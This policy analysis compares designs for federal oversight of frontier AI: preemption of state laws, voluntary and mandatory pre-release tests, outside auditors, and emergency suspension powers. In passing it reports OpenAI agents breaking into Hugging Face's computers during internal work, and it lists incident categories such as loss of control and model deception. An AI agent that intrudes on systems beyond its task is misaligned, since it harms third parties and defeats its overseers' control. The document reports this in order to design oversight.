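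The federal standards started thin but grew stronger. In 1970 Congress required a 90 percent cut in the main pollutants from cars within about five years. Carmakers missed the deadlines, and Congress and the EPA extended them. In 1977 Congress relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides. But carmakers installed catalytic converters, and Congress tightened the law in 1990. According to the EPA, new passenger vehicles now emit 98 to 99 percent less of most tailpipe pollutants than those of the 1960s.

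Most of that improvement is hard to credit to California alone, because demanding federal standards applied in every state. But California often went first, and the federal government followed once carmakers had shown that a standard was achievable. The same thing happened with greenhouse gases. The Obama administration announced national limits in 2009, after California and other states had adopted their own. California agreed to accept cars that met the federal limits, so carmakers could follow a single rule that was stricter for the country as a whole.

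The exception is vulnerable because it depends on federal permission. The Bush administration refused California's request for a greenhouse gas waiver, and the Obama administration granted it in 2009. The first Trump administration withdrew a later waiver in 2019, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022.

In 2025 Congress went further and canceled three California waivers under the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority cancel a recent agency rule. One waiver covered the state's plan to end sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035. The Government Accountability Office and the Senate parliamentarian had both concluded that waivers are not rules, but the Senate voted 51 to 44 to cancel the waiver for that plan. President Trump signed the resolutions on 12 June, and California and ten other states sued the same day.

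In February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, along with the federal limits on emissions of those gases from vehicles. The agency has argued that states still cannot set their own limits. If the courts accept that position, federal law will not limit these emissions and will bar states from doing so, which is the outcome critics of preemption fear most.

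Congress needed only 51 Senate votes to cancel the waivers in 2025 because they were agency decisions. If an AI law itself gave states the right to exceed the federal standard, with no waiver needed, removing that right would normally take 60 votes. If the law instead required the Commerce Department to approve each stricter state rule, those rules would be much easier to overturn.

### Comparing the four cases

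| | Strength of the federal standard | Room left to states | Time to the next major reform | Measured outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages (2004) | Thin | Almost none over national banks' loan terms, full over independent lenders | 6 years, after a financial crisis | Exempted loans became riskier, by a disputed amount |
| Junk email (2003) | Thin | Rules against false or deceptive messages | None in 23 years | 97 percent of sampled spam broke the law in its first year |
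| Chemicals (1976) | Strong on paper, weak in use | Wide until the EPA acted on a chemical | 40 years | Five existing chemicals or groups restricted |
| Car exhaust (1967) | Modest at first, demanding from 1970 | California's standards, which other states may copy | 3 years | New cars 98 to 99 percent cleaner for most pollutants |

The critics' best evidence comes from mortgages and email, where thin federal standards removed protections that states had already passed, and nothing of equal strength replaced them for years. But leaving states room to regulate didn't guarantee quick progress either, since the chemicals law did so and still went unreformed for forty years. The best outcome came from a strict federal law that overrode nearly every state.

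The evidence is also much stronger in some rows than in others. Only the mortgage studies compare companies that escaped state law with companies that did not. The email figures show that people broke the law, but they don't show that another law would have worked. The chemicals and car cases are histories in which courts, technology and elections changed at the same time as the rules.

### Cases that favor a single federal rule

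The choice of these four cases can influence the result. They are well known partly because people fought over them, and the mortgage rule attracted researchers because a crisis followed it. Few economists will study a modest federal standard that replaces a few state laws if nothing goes wrong. In all four cases, at least one state wanted to do more, so they leave out fields where the states would have done nothing.

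Appliance standards are a counterexample. California began setting energy standards for refrigerators and other products in the 1970s, and more states followed. Manufacturers then negotiated with environmental groups for national standards that would override the state ones, and Congress enacted them in 1987. New refrigerators now use roughly three-quarters less energy than those of the early 1970s. The federal standards were demanding, which is probably why environmental groups accepted the preemption. But the Energy Department later fell years behind on updating them, and states had to sue to make it catch up.

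Drug regulation supports the idea that a thin federal law can grow, although in this case it took 32 years and a disaster. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 mostly required honest labels, and companies could sell new medicines without testing their safety. In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. Federal inspectors could seize it only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol. The next year Congress required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. The 1906 law had provided federal inspectors, a legal basis for seizing the bottles and a clear example of what was missing.

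The mortgage studies also contain some evidence for federal oversight. Di Maggio and Kermani cite research showing that federal bank supervisors lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state supervisors did. Ding and colleagues found that national banks' loans were less likely to default than those of independent companies, both before and after the rule. State laws also had drawbacks. Di Maggio and Kermani summarize research showing that lenders made fewer subprime loans in states with strong laws. Some of the people those lenders turned away would surely have repaid.

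A federal agency can supervise companies more strictly than states do, even when its written rules are weaker. The 2004 rule was a problem because the OCC removed the state limits, assuming its own supervision would be enough.

### What does not carry over to AI

The AI industry differs from all four of these, and most of all from email. Spammers were numerous, anonymous and often abroad. The FRONTIER Act would cover a few companies with offices, lawyers and a lot to lose, so the very low compliance figures for CAN-SPAM are a poor guide to how they would behave. Carmakers are a better comparison because they are also few and large and usually sell the same product in every state. That comparison would weaken if developers abroad, or people who modify openly released models, became the main source of danger.

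The mortgage rule exempted some lenders from state law but not others, and part of the harm came from competition between the two groups. A federal AI ceiling would free all frontier developers from the same state rules at once, so no company could gain an advantage by changing its regulator. But a careful developer might still cut corners to keep up with a careless one.

The state AI laws at stake also differ from the mortgage laws, which banned or limited specific practices and which researchers have linked to fewer risky loans. Nobody has yet measured whether SB 53 and its counterparts make models safer, and losing them would probably do less harm than losing North Carolina's mortgage law did.

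The thin ceiling on mortgages took more than six years to reform, and the other thin ceiling took longer. If Congress passed a thin AI ceiling in 2027 and correcting it took as long as the mortgage reform did, the correction would come in 2033, well after the 2027 to 2029 period in which Bullock expects the states to act.

People can also learn less from experience when harms are rare and very large. Ding and colleagues began with a set of loans that included more than 400,000 foreclosures, enough to compare one group of lenders with another. A catastrophe caused by frontier AI might not happen for ten years even if the rules were much too weak, so officials would learn little from one year without one. Even mortgage officials, who had millions of loans to look at, saw reassuring data until 2006.

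A national AI ceiling would also remove the comparison that made the mortgage studies possible. No developer would remain under the stricter state rules, so if models became more dangerous, researchers could not compare affected companies with unaffected ones to see whether preemption was the cause. A floor that let Illinois require more than Texas would not help researchers much either, because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country. Incident reports would be the best remaining evidence, which is a reason to make them detailed and to start collecting them before any state law is overridden.

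## Voluntary reviews and mandatory tests before release

Incident reports describe things that have already gone wrong. A review before release could catch a dangerous model while the developer still controls every copy, but its value depends on what happens after reviewers find a problem. In the weakest designs the company decides how to respond, while in the strongest a federal official can block the release.

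The Trump administration has set up two voluntary schemes. OpenAI and Anthropic have each proposed a mandatory one, and two groups of senators have worked on proposals of their own.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would therefore fall outside the scheme. The NSA and the other lead agencies only have to consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

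Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", organizations that get early access so they can strengthen their defenses. The government also helps choose those partners. News reports often described the 30 days as a period before public release, which is a later step.

The order requires nothing of a company whose model does badly, and it does not change state law. It also says that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, but that limits only the order itself. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export law to force Fable 5 off the market, which Bullock called "a de facto licensing regime".

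Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that officials had considered a stronger order: they debated mandatory approval of new systems, and an earlier draft allowed 90 days for review. Trump called off a signing ceremony in late May because he "didn't like certain aspects" of the text and worried about competition with China. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final order.

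Officials had 60 days to design the framework. They had finished by 3 August and planned to meet the companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

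Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because the test questions might help an attacker, but that reason doesn't apply to the scheme's rules or the names of participating companies. A voluntary review relies partly on embarrassment, and a company can't be embarrassed for declining if nobody outside the government knows it declined.

### The White House accord

The accord that Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September has the opposite arrangement, because the names are public and the government does no testing. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* describes four layers of checks that each company promises to set up:

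1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends). They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and are meant to stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the process and receives the reports.

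The accord covers more kinds of risk than the executive order, and it applies during a model's development as well as at its release. But the company still decides whether to release the model. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, so outsiders may never learn what the auditor found.

The executives signed the accord for Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

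The promises became a little more specific on 3 December, when officials met the signatories. By the end of the month, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance, according to the White House, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An auditor hired in December may therefore have little to measure the controls against until the company sets those standards.

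### What a review adds when a company can decline

The executive order could do some good without giving anyone the power to stop a release. It created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, for finding software flaws and distributing patches. Suppose government testers find that a new model can break into a common type of hospital software. The software's maker might have a patch ready within 30 days, and hospitals could install it before criminals got the model. The model's developer would have little reason to refuse this kind of help.

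Other dangers cannot be patched. If the testers found that a model gave expert help with a biological weapon, someone would have to add safeguards or hold the model back, and both schemes leave that decision solely to the developer. The developer might well agree, but one that is behind its rivals and short of money has the most to lose from waiting and the strongest reason to decline the review.

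The accord gives the government less new information but may put more pressure on the company. If one of the six withdrew, journalists and customers would notice. A company that publicly said it followed the accord but didn't might also face a deception claim under ordinary consumer protection law.

Officials can also make a voluntary review hard to refuse. The threat of another order like the one against Fable 5 probably makes companies more cooperative, but it also gives officials something close to the power to block releases, without any of the limits Congress would have put on that power.

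### OpenAI's mandatory test without a veto

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law in the same week as the order. The law would require testing but leave the final decision with the developer. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examined the blueprint provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

CAISI would test the most capable models before public release, checking their dangerous abilities and how well the developer's safeguards worked, and then recommend changes. The developer would have to publish the findings and say how it had responded, but it could release the model anyway. The law would set a deadline for each test, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

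OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on "the same frontier safety risks" but let states regulate subjects such as youth protection and electricity. It calls this "reverse federalism" because Congress would first adopt the rules that California, New York and Illinois had developed. Khan expects years of lawsuits over what "the same frontier safety risks" means unless Congress defines it precisely. She also warns that preemption could start long before CAISI's tests work.

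The blueprint has reasonable grounds for both of its limits. A single official who could veto any model would have too much power over a very important technology, and Khan accepts that avoiding this is a legitimate aim. Without a deadline, an agency could hold back a product by never finishing its review.

But the two limits together make the mandatory test much weaker than it sounds. Khan points out that it would constrain developers least when CAISI was busiest. A developer that expected a bad result could even submit its model when several rivals were submitting theirs. She suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

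Khan thinks the $100 million a year in the June House draft would cover the computing, because testing a model costs far less than training one. Hiring is harder, because qualified people could earn much more at the companies they would be testing. Roll Call reported that the draft would have allowed CAISI to pay some technical experts more, but would also have ended the office's authorities after three years. That time limit could have made recruitment harder.

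The people with the right experience mostly come from frontier developers, and many will want to go back. OpenAI proposes tours of duty in government but doesn't say how to handle the conflicts of interest. Khan would add rules on recusal and a waiting period between jobs.

### Staff or legal power

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on staff. Suppose CAISI finishes 60 percent of its tests on time, a finished test detects 70 percent of dangerous models, and companies hold back 80 percent of the models that do badly.

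| Design | Calculation | Dangerous models held back |
|---|---|---|
| No power to block, too few staff | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 | 34% |
| Power to block, too few staff, automatic release after the deadline | 0.6 × 0.7 | 42% |
| No power to block, enough staff to finish every test | 0.7 × 0.8 | 56% |
| Power to block, and the model waits until the test is finished | 0.7 | 70% |

Here, hiring enough staff does more good than adding a power to block releases, but only if companies usually hold back models that fail the tests. If they held back only 30 percent of those models, a fully staffed agency without a veto would stop 21 percent of dangerous models, half as many as an understaffed agency with a veto.

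OpenAI has held back a model that fell short of its own safety standards, which is some evidence for the higher figure. But its agents had already broken into another company's computers that year, and Congress was paying attention. A developer might behave differently without a recent incident or scrutiny from Congress, or if a rival were about to overtake it.

The 70 percent may be optimistic too. No accepted test exists for loss of control, or for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the methods with the developers, using measurements that the developers supply. Some reliance on these companies is unavoidable because they have most of the expertise. Khan worries that a law based on benchmarks the industry wrote would be "in effect, an industry regime", whoever enforced it. She wants CAISI to publish its methods, keep the final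 say over their wording and have outsiders validate them.

She also asks why the blueprint relies so heavily on private assessors for its other checks. Because there are roughly five frontier developers, the government could do these checks itself, with easier access to the classified information that some tests need.

### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework eight days after OpenAI's document. Khan describes it as a testing regime modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in which the government could block a deployment that failed testing or reverse one that had already happened.

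The comparison with aviation is fair in several ways. The FAA certifies an aircraft design before airlines can fly passengers in it, and it can ground every aircraft of that type if a fault appears later. But its history shows that legal power isn't enough. The FAA lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the certification work, partly because it lacks the staff, and it certified Boeing's 737 MAX without fully understanding a new flight control system. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, before the agency grounded the rest in March 2019.

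A power to reverse a deployment would work well for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, since the company can switch it off. It would do little about open-weight models, which anyone can download and copy. The government would have to make the right decision about those models before release, so Congress might reasonably require a longer test for them.

Reviews and tests tied to release also miss how companies use a model beforehand. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were doing internal work, so a test before public release might have come too late to stop them. OpenAI's blueprint partly addresses this by requiring periodic outside assessments of powerful models that companies use internally. Congress could go further and require the first test before a company gives a new model broad access to the internet.

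### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Like the state frontier laws, it covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing program. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department requested, which could include the model's code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not release the system and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

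The bill would block a model's release if its developer refused the test, but it does not set a score that the model must reach. A developer could cooperate fully, receive an alarming report and still release the model. The department would use what it learned to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within about a year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The Energy Department is a sensible choice of tester. Its national laboratories have nuclear weapons experts, staff with security clearances and large classified computers, which CAISI would take years to assemble. The main worry is security, because a single department would hold the most valuable secrets of every frontier developer. The department has long experience protecting nuclear secrets, and it might not need permanent copies of the model weights if it could test them at the company.

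The bill has no preemption clause, so states could continue to require safety plans, audits and incident reports. It is also less strict than it first appears, and Congress could pass it without first agreeing on how much danger is unacceptable. But until Congress decides that, the government might discover a serious danger in a model and have no power under the act to stop its release.

### The Senate draft

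Senate negotiators have tried to go further. In September, Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* described a proposal that Republican majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing. It would apply to the most advanced models and has three main parts.

Developers would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. States could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons.

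Four days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send in government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable. Unlike a court in a negligence case, though, an official could ask whether the steps were reasonable without waiting for someone to be hurt.

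*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the negotiators had not published a text and disagreed about who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

Whether the company or the government must go to court first could matter as much as who tests the model. If officials could block a model and leave the company to sue, the model would usually stay off the market during the case. If the government had to persuade a judge first, the company might release the model before the judge ruled. For an open-weight model, the case would then be pointless because people would already have copies. A compromise would let officials impose a short block themselves but require a judge's approval to extend it. The FRONTIER Act also includes an emergency power to suspend models.

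By 29 September the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the election and the new Congress, unless there was bipartisan agreement. Their article appeared on the morning of the day Trump signed the accord, so the accord did not cause the deadlock. It may still make the deadlock easier to accept, because members who would rather not legislate can now say that the companies have accepted outside auditors.

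The election also makes a quick agreement less likely. Democrats take control of the Senate in January, so Klobuchar has less reason to accept Cruz's terms on preemption before then. Trump said in mid-September that existing authorities were adequate, which Reuters took as a sign that he wouldn't sign new rules.

### How the designs differ

The table compares the two voluntary schemes with OpenAI's blueprint and the two Senate proposals.

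| | Models covered | Tester | Deadline for a test | If a model does badly | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Those above a secret NSA threshold for cyber ability | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Up to 30 days of access | The developer decides | Unaffected |
| White House accord | Frontier models of the companies that signed | Internal teams and a hired auditor | None | The company is supposed to fix the problem | Unaffected |
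| OpenAI's blueprint | The most capable, before public release | CAISI | Set by law, with automatic permission if CAISI misses it | The developer may release it but must publish the findings | Overrides state laws on frontier safety |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Energy Department | None | The developer may release it if it has cooperated | Unaffected |
| Senate draft | The most advanced | Disputed | Unsettled | The government may block it | Overrides state laws on certain catastrophic risks |

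OpenAI's blueprint is the hardest of these to justify as a bargain, because states would lose their power over frontier safety in exchange for a test that cannot stop a release. The blueprint includes other federal duties, such as audits and whistleblower protections, but those mostly repeat or extend what the states already have. The Senate draft would require a similar concession from the states, but it would create a power that no state now has.

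### A strong review with a ceiling or a weak one with a floor

The choice between a strong review with a ceiling and a weak review with a floor depends largely on how much one trusts federal officials. On the invented scale from the earlier example, present state laws are worth 3, and a stronger state law, which the states have an even chance of passing, would be worth 6. Suppose a strong federal review is worth 8 if officials use their powers and 2 if they neglect them. A weak review is worth 4 if officials enforce it and less than 3 if they don't.

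| | Officials use their powers | Officials neglect them |
|---|---|---|
| Strong review, ceiling | 8 | 2 |
| Weak review, floor | 5 | 4.5 |

The states provide most of the protection in the second row, so federal neglect takes away only half a point, compared with six under the ceiling. The strong review is the better choice if officials are more than about 45 percent likely to use their powers. If the states were certain to pass nothing more, that threshold would fall to 20 percent, because the weak review would be worth only 4 points if officials used their powers and 3 if they didn't.

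A single percentage doesn't account for changes in officials. Someone might trust one administration and distrust the next, but a ceiling would apply under both. For people who expect long periods of neglect, a weak review with a floor is the safer choice. People who expect a catastrophic model within a few years might still accept the ceiling, because the states have no classified tests and no practical way to run them. Stronger state audits would be a poor substitute for a federal government that could stop such a model in time.

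Rather than accept either package whole, Congress could reserve release decisions for the federal government and leave states free to require more disclosure and to hear lawsuits. The case for a single national authority is much stronger for the decision to release a model than for the rules around it. If fifty states could each require their own test before release, the slowest would determine when a model could be released nationwide. A second incident report or a stricter audit doesn't delay a release in the same way. Companies would probably resist this arrangement because it would give them less relief from state law, but it would leave some protection in place if the federal reviewers did nothing.

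### Delay, political abuse and established companies

Critics say that a power to block releases would slow down useful products. The concern is serious because a model that finds security flaws helps defenders too. Anthropic dealt with this by giving Mythos to a small group of partners first and adding 150 organizations in June. A government review could run during such a limited release, so that defenders could use the model while officials tested it. The executive order puts the review before the partners' access, which adds a delay that may be unnecessary.

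Updates are a harder problem, because developers change their models often. Testing every small change would leave CAISI no time for the important ones, but testing only large changes would let a company make a model much more dangerous in small steps. The standards could also go out of date. Khan notes that federal law requires an agency to take public comment and give a reasoned explanation before it rewrites binding rules. Congress could reduce the delay by putting the broad criteria in formal rules and letting the testers choose the individual tests.

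Political abuse is a real danger under the present administration. The Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its models, and the company sued. The NSA, which sets the threshold under the executive order, is part of that department, though it kept working with Anthropic. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that involving the government in choosing early partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies at odds with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

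His warning concerned a voluntary scheme, so keeping reviews voluntary does not remove the danger. The executive order states that it gives nobody a right to sue the government. A company that officials treated unfairly would have a better chance under a statute that listed the permitted grounds for blocking a release, required written evidence, and provided a prompt hearing before a judge.

Courts are less useful when an administration lets a friendly company release a dangerous model, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Publishing the test results would help, since Congress and the public could then see which warnings officials had ignored. State authority would also help, and limiting it is another drawback of combining a federal power to block releases with a broad ceiling on state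 law.

The remaining objection is that tests protect established companies from new rivals. Khan compares the tests to a tollbooth for startups entering the frontier tier, and says the effect depends on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays. The fee is probably the smaller problem, because a company that trains a model with 10^26 operations has already spent far more on computing than a test would cost. Waiting three months for permission could hurt a startup much more, because it may have no income from sales, while a large rival can keep selling its older models. The government could pay for the tests and test models in the order companies submit them.

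Established companies would also have helped write the tests, so the tests would suit the safeguards those companies already use. A newcomer with different but equally good safeguards might fail. CAISI could let a developer propose another way to show that a danger is under control, but judging an unfamiliar method takes more expert time than running a standard test.

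## Outside audits with emergency powers

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have private auditors do much of the checking that OpenAI's blueprint assigns to CAISI. Their proposal has gone through three versions: the Great American AI Act draft in June, the FRONTIER Act in July, and the revision Trahan summarized on 19 November. The June draft relied on audits and on lawsuits by attorneys general. The July bill added a power to suspend a model, but only when it poses an imminent danger.

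### How the proposal changed

The table leaves out preemption. Its last column is based on Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico. A dash means they do not mention the subject. Trahan has not released the full text of her revision.

| | June draft | July bill | November revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $50 million, with more duties above $500 million | All frontier developers, with more duties in two higher tiers | — |
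| Main duties | Safety framework, model reports, audits | The same, plus registration with Commerce | Adds disclosure about recursive self-improvement |
| Outside audits | An IVO checks compliance and adequacy every six months | A yearly compliance audit for large developers, plus continuing IVO assessment for the largest | Adds audits of recursive self-improvement |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | — (covers more incidents) |
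| Whistleblowers | Protected if they report violations of federal law | No section | — |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation per day | The same, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order | — |
| Enforcers | U.S. attorney general and states that opt in | The same, plus Commerce through emergency orders | — |

The July bill shortened the reporting period for incidents and made it begin earlier. Under the June draft, a developer has 15 days to report an incident after it "discovers" one. Under the July bill, the developer has 72 hours after it learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it cannot wait for its own investigation to finish.

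But the July bill narrowed the definition of an incident. The June draft included any failure of a model's safeguards. The July bill instead lists harm from a catastrophic risk, unauthorized access to a model's weights, loss of control, and deception by the model. If users got past a model's filters and obtained instructions for a biological weapon, but nobody used them, the developer would have had to report this under the June draft but apparently not under the July bill. Trahan's November changes may make some of these cases reportable again.

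The loss of the whistleblower section matters for audits too, because auditors can only examine records they know to ask for. The June draft from the U.S. House of Representatives would have given workers who suffered retaliation their jobs back and double back pay, and no employment contract could have waived those rights. But it covered people who spoke to regulators, Congress or a supervisor, and did not list IVOs, so an employee who told the auditor about a hidden test result might have had no protection. The July bill lets members of the public report incidents confidentially, and employees could use that option, but confidentiality is little help to someone whose employer guesses who made the report.

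### Duties by size of company

Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsors the July bill, defends its tiers on the ground that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Each tier keeps the duties of the one below it:

1. Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new frontier model, including the results of its risk assessments, and must report critical safety incidents.
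2. A large frontier developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must also publish a safety framework and follow it, send Commerce regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, and hire an outside firm each year to audit its compliance.
3. A very large frontier developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also hire an IVO to assess its safeguards continuously.

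The yearly auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, while the IVO judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. The IVO must report at least every six months and send each report to Commerce and the company at the same time, which makes it harder for the company to negotiate the wording before Commerce sees it. The IVO also assesses models that the company uses only internally, like the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

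The June draft required every developer with yearly revenue above $500 million to have an IVO. The July bill exempts some of these developers from any outside judgment of whether their safeguards are adequate. They could pass the yearly audit with a weak framework as long as they followed it and it met Commerce's minimum requirements.

The tiers also favor companies that spend heavily but sell little. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* points out that the June draft's revenue thresholds would leave out a major lab with no revenue, such as Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence. The July bill would require such a lab to report incidents if it trained a frontier model, but would not require a framework or audit. If the lab never released a model, it would not have to publish a model report. Congress could fix this by letting high spending alone put a company in a higher tier.

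The U.S. House of Representatives text of the July bill gives the largest existing developers one year to hire an IVO, starting the day Commerce first licenses one with room for a client. Commerce must write the licensing rules within 180 days, but that deadline does not apply to the first license, so Commerce could postpone IVO assessments indefinitely by licensing nobody.

### When the danger is imminent

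Suppose a very large developer sells a model that finds and repairs flaws in software. Its IVO discovers an easy way around the model's filters and learns that a criminal group is already using it to prepare an attack on the electricity grid. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the July bill would then work as follows:

1. Once the IVO determines that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary.
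2. The secretary can issue a provisional order restricting or suspending the model on a preliminary determination. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip this if there is no time. The order expires after 45 days.
3. To keep the restrictions in place, the secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. Renewing it takes a fresh finding.

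If a final order directly followed a provisional one, the restrictions could last 135 days before the secretary had to justify a renewal. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The company could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to defend the order, and could then go to federal court in Washington. A company that ignored the provisional order for all 45 days could owe $450 million for a single violation, and a willful violation would be a crime.

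The June draft was much weaker here. It gave an IVO seven days to refer an imminent danger to the U.S. attorney general and participating states, but only if the developer's failure to comply with the audit section caused the danger. A company could have followed every rule and still had a very dangerous model. An attorney general could have asked a court to enforce the law's duties, but a judge who found the company in compliance would have had nothing to enforce.

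Under the July bill, the IVO still cannot suspend the model on its own. The commerce secretary must consider the referral but can decide to do nothing.

The definition of the emergency is also loose. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". But it already defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, and such a chance can be present today even if the disaster is years away. Read literally, this definition might extend the emergency power to almost any model with seriously inadequate safeguards. A company would reply that "imminent" has to add something, and a court would probably agree, since the section is about emergencies. Until a court did, the secretary could read the power too narrowly or too broadly, depending on how cautious or aggressive they were.

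The July bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might get around this with export controls in another case like Fable 5, so Congress should specify in the bill when officials may still use those controls on a model.

### When the danger is serious but not imminent

Now suppose that nobody is using the workaround yet and the IVO expects attackers to need about a year to exploit it. The IVO concludes that the safeguards are inadequate and recommends stronger filters. The company refuses because the filters would also block many legitimate customers.

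The IVO would describe the deficiency and its recommendation in its next report. It would have no duty to refer the matter to the secretary, and on the ordinary reading of "imminent", the secretary would have no basis for an emergency order. The company could apparently keep selling the model, even though Commerce had the IVO's finding that the safeguards were not good enough.

Officials would still have some leverage. If the company had promised those filters in its framework, or if Commerce's minimum requirements included them, leaving them out would break the law. The U.S. attorney general or a participating state could then seek an injunction and up to $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year for one violation. California's cap is $1 million in total for each violation. But a company that had promised little would be much harder to sue. Commerce could raise its minimum requirements,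 but it would have to take public comments first, and the attackers might be ready before the new rule was final.

The IVO's report would also be strong evidence in a negligence case if the attack took place. The threat of a lawsuit might persuade the company to add the filters, but it would not help the hospitals and households that lost power before it did.

A determined official might find more authority in the text. The bill requires Commerce's licensing rules to cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", and another passage mentions "corrective action obligations". But the first phrase appears among rules for licensing IVOs, where it could mean only that an IVO must correct its own mistakes. A company ordered to change its model would argue that Congress would have stated such an important power plainly.

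### What a corrective order could add

Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the IVO model, strongly supports the July bill but wants the government to have more tools to make companies "close identified gaps in risk mitigation early". One such tool would be a corrective order requiring a developer to fix a deficiency before the danger became imminent. Lau and colleagues do not mention corrective orders in their account of Trahan's revision, so it is unclear whether her full text will include them.

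In the example, Commerce could review the IVO's report and give the company 60 days to add the filters or show that another safeguard worked just as well. The company would face daily penalties if it missed the deadline. The model could stay on the market during the repair, which would be finished about ten months before attackers were ready.

Without corrective orders, a worried secretary has to choose between doing nothing and suspending a product that many people use. Most officials would probably wait, and some would be tempted to call a distant danger imminent. The milder power to order corrections would make both mistakes less likely.

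The main objection is that a lower threshold gives officials more room for abuse. Imminent disasters are rare, but an auditor can nearly always recommend an improvement, so an administration that disliked a company could keep ordering changes. Congress could limit this by allowing a corrective order only after an IVO has found a deficiency, and by giving the company the same hearing it would get in an emergency. The order should specify the result the company must achieve and leave the method to its engineers.

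### Whether benefits outweigh the risk

A corrective order would need a standard for deciding when safeguards are inadequate. Under both House texts, a model has "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each.

This benchmark would let a very useful model carry a great deal of avoidable risk. Suppose a model is worth $50 billion a year to society and has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, well below the benefit, so the model meets the benchmark. A safeguard costing $500 million a year that halved the chance of disaster would prevent $5 billion of expected harm a year, ten times its cost, but the benchmark wouldn't require it. The model would pass with any yearly chance of disaster below 5 percent.

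Ordinary negligence law would usually be stricter, because courts consider whether a precaution was worth taking, not just whether the product does more good than harm. An IVO could still recommend the safeguard, but only as advice, since the bill's corrective actions are those "necessary to achieve" the acceptable level. Congress could require a model to pass both tests. The Senate negotiators' proposed duty of care is closer to the negligence approach.

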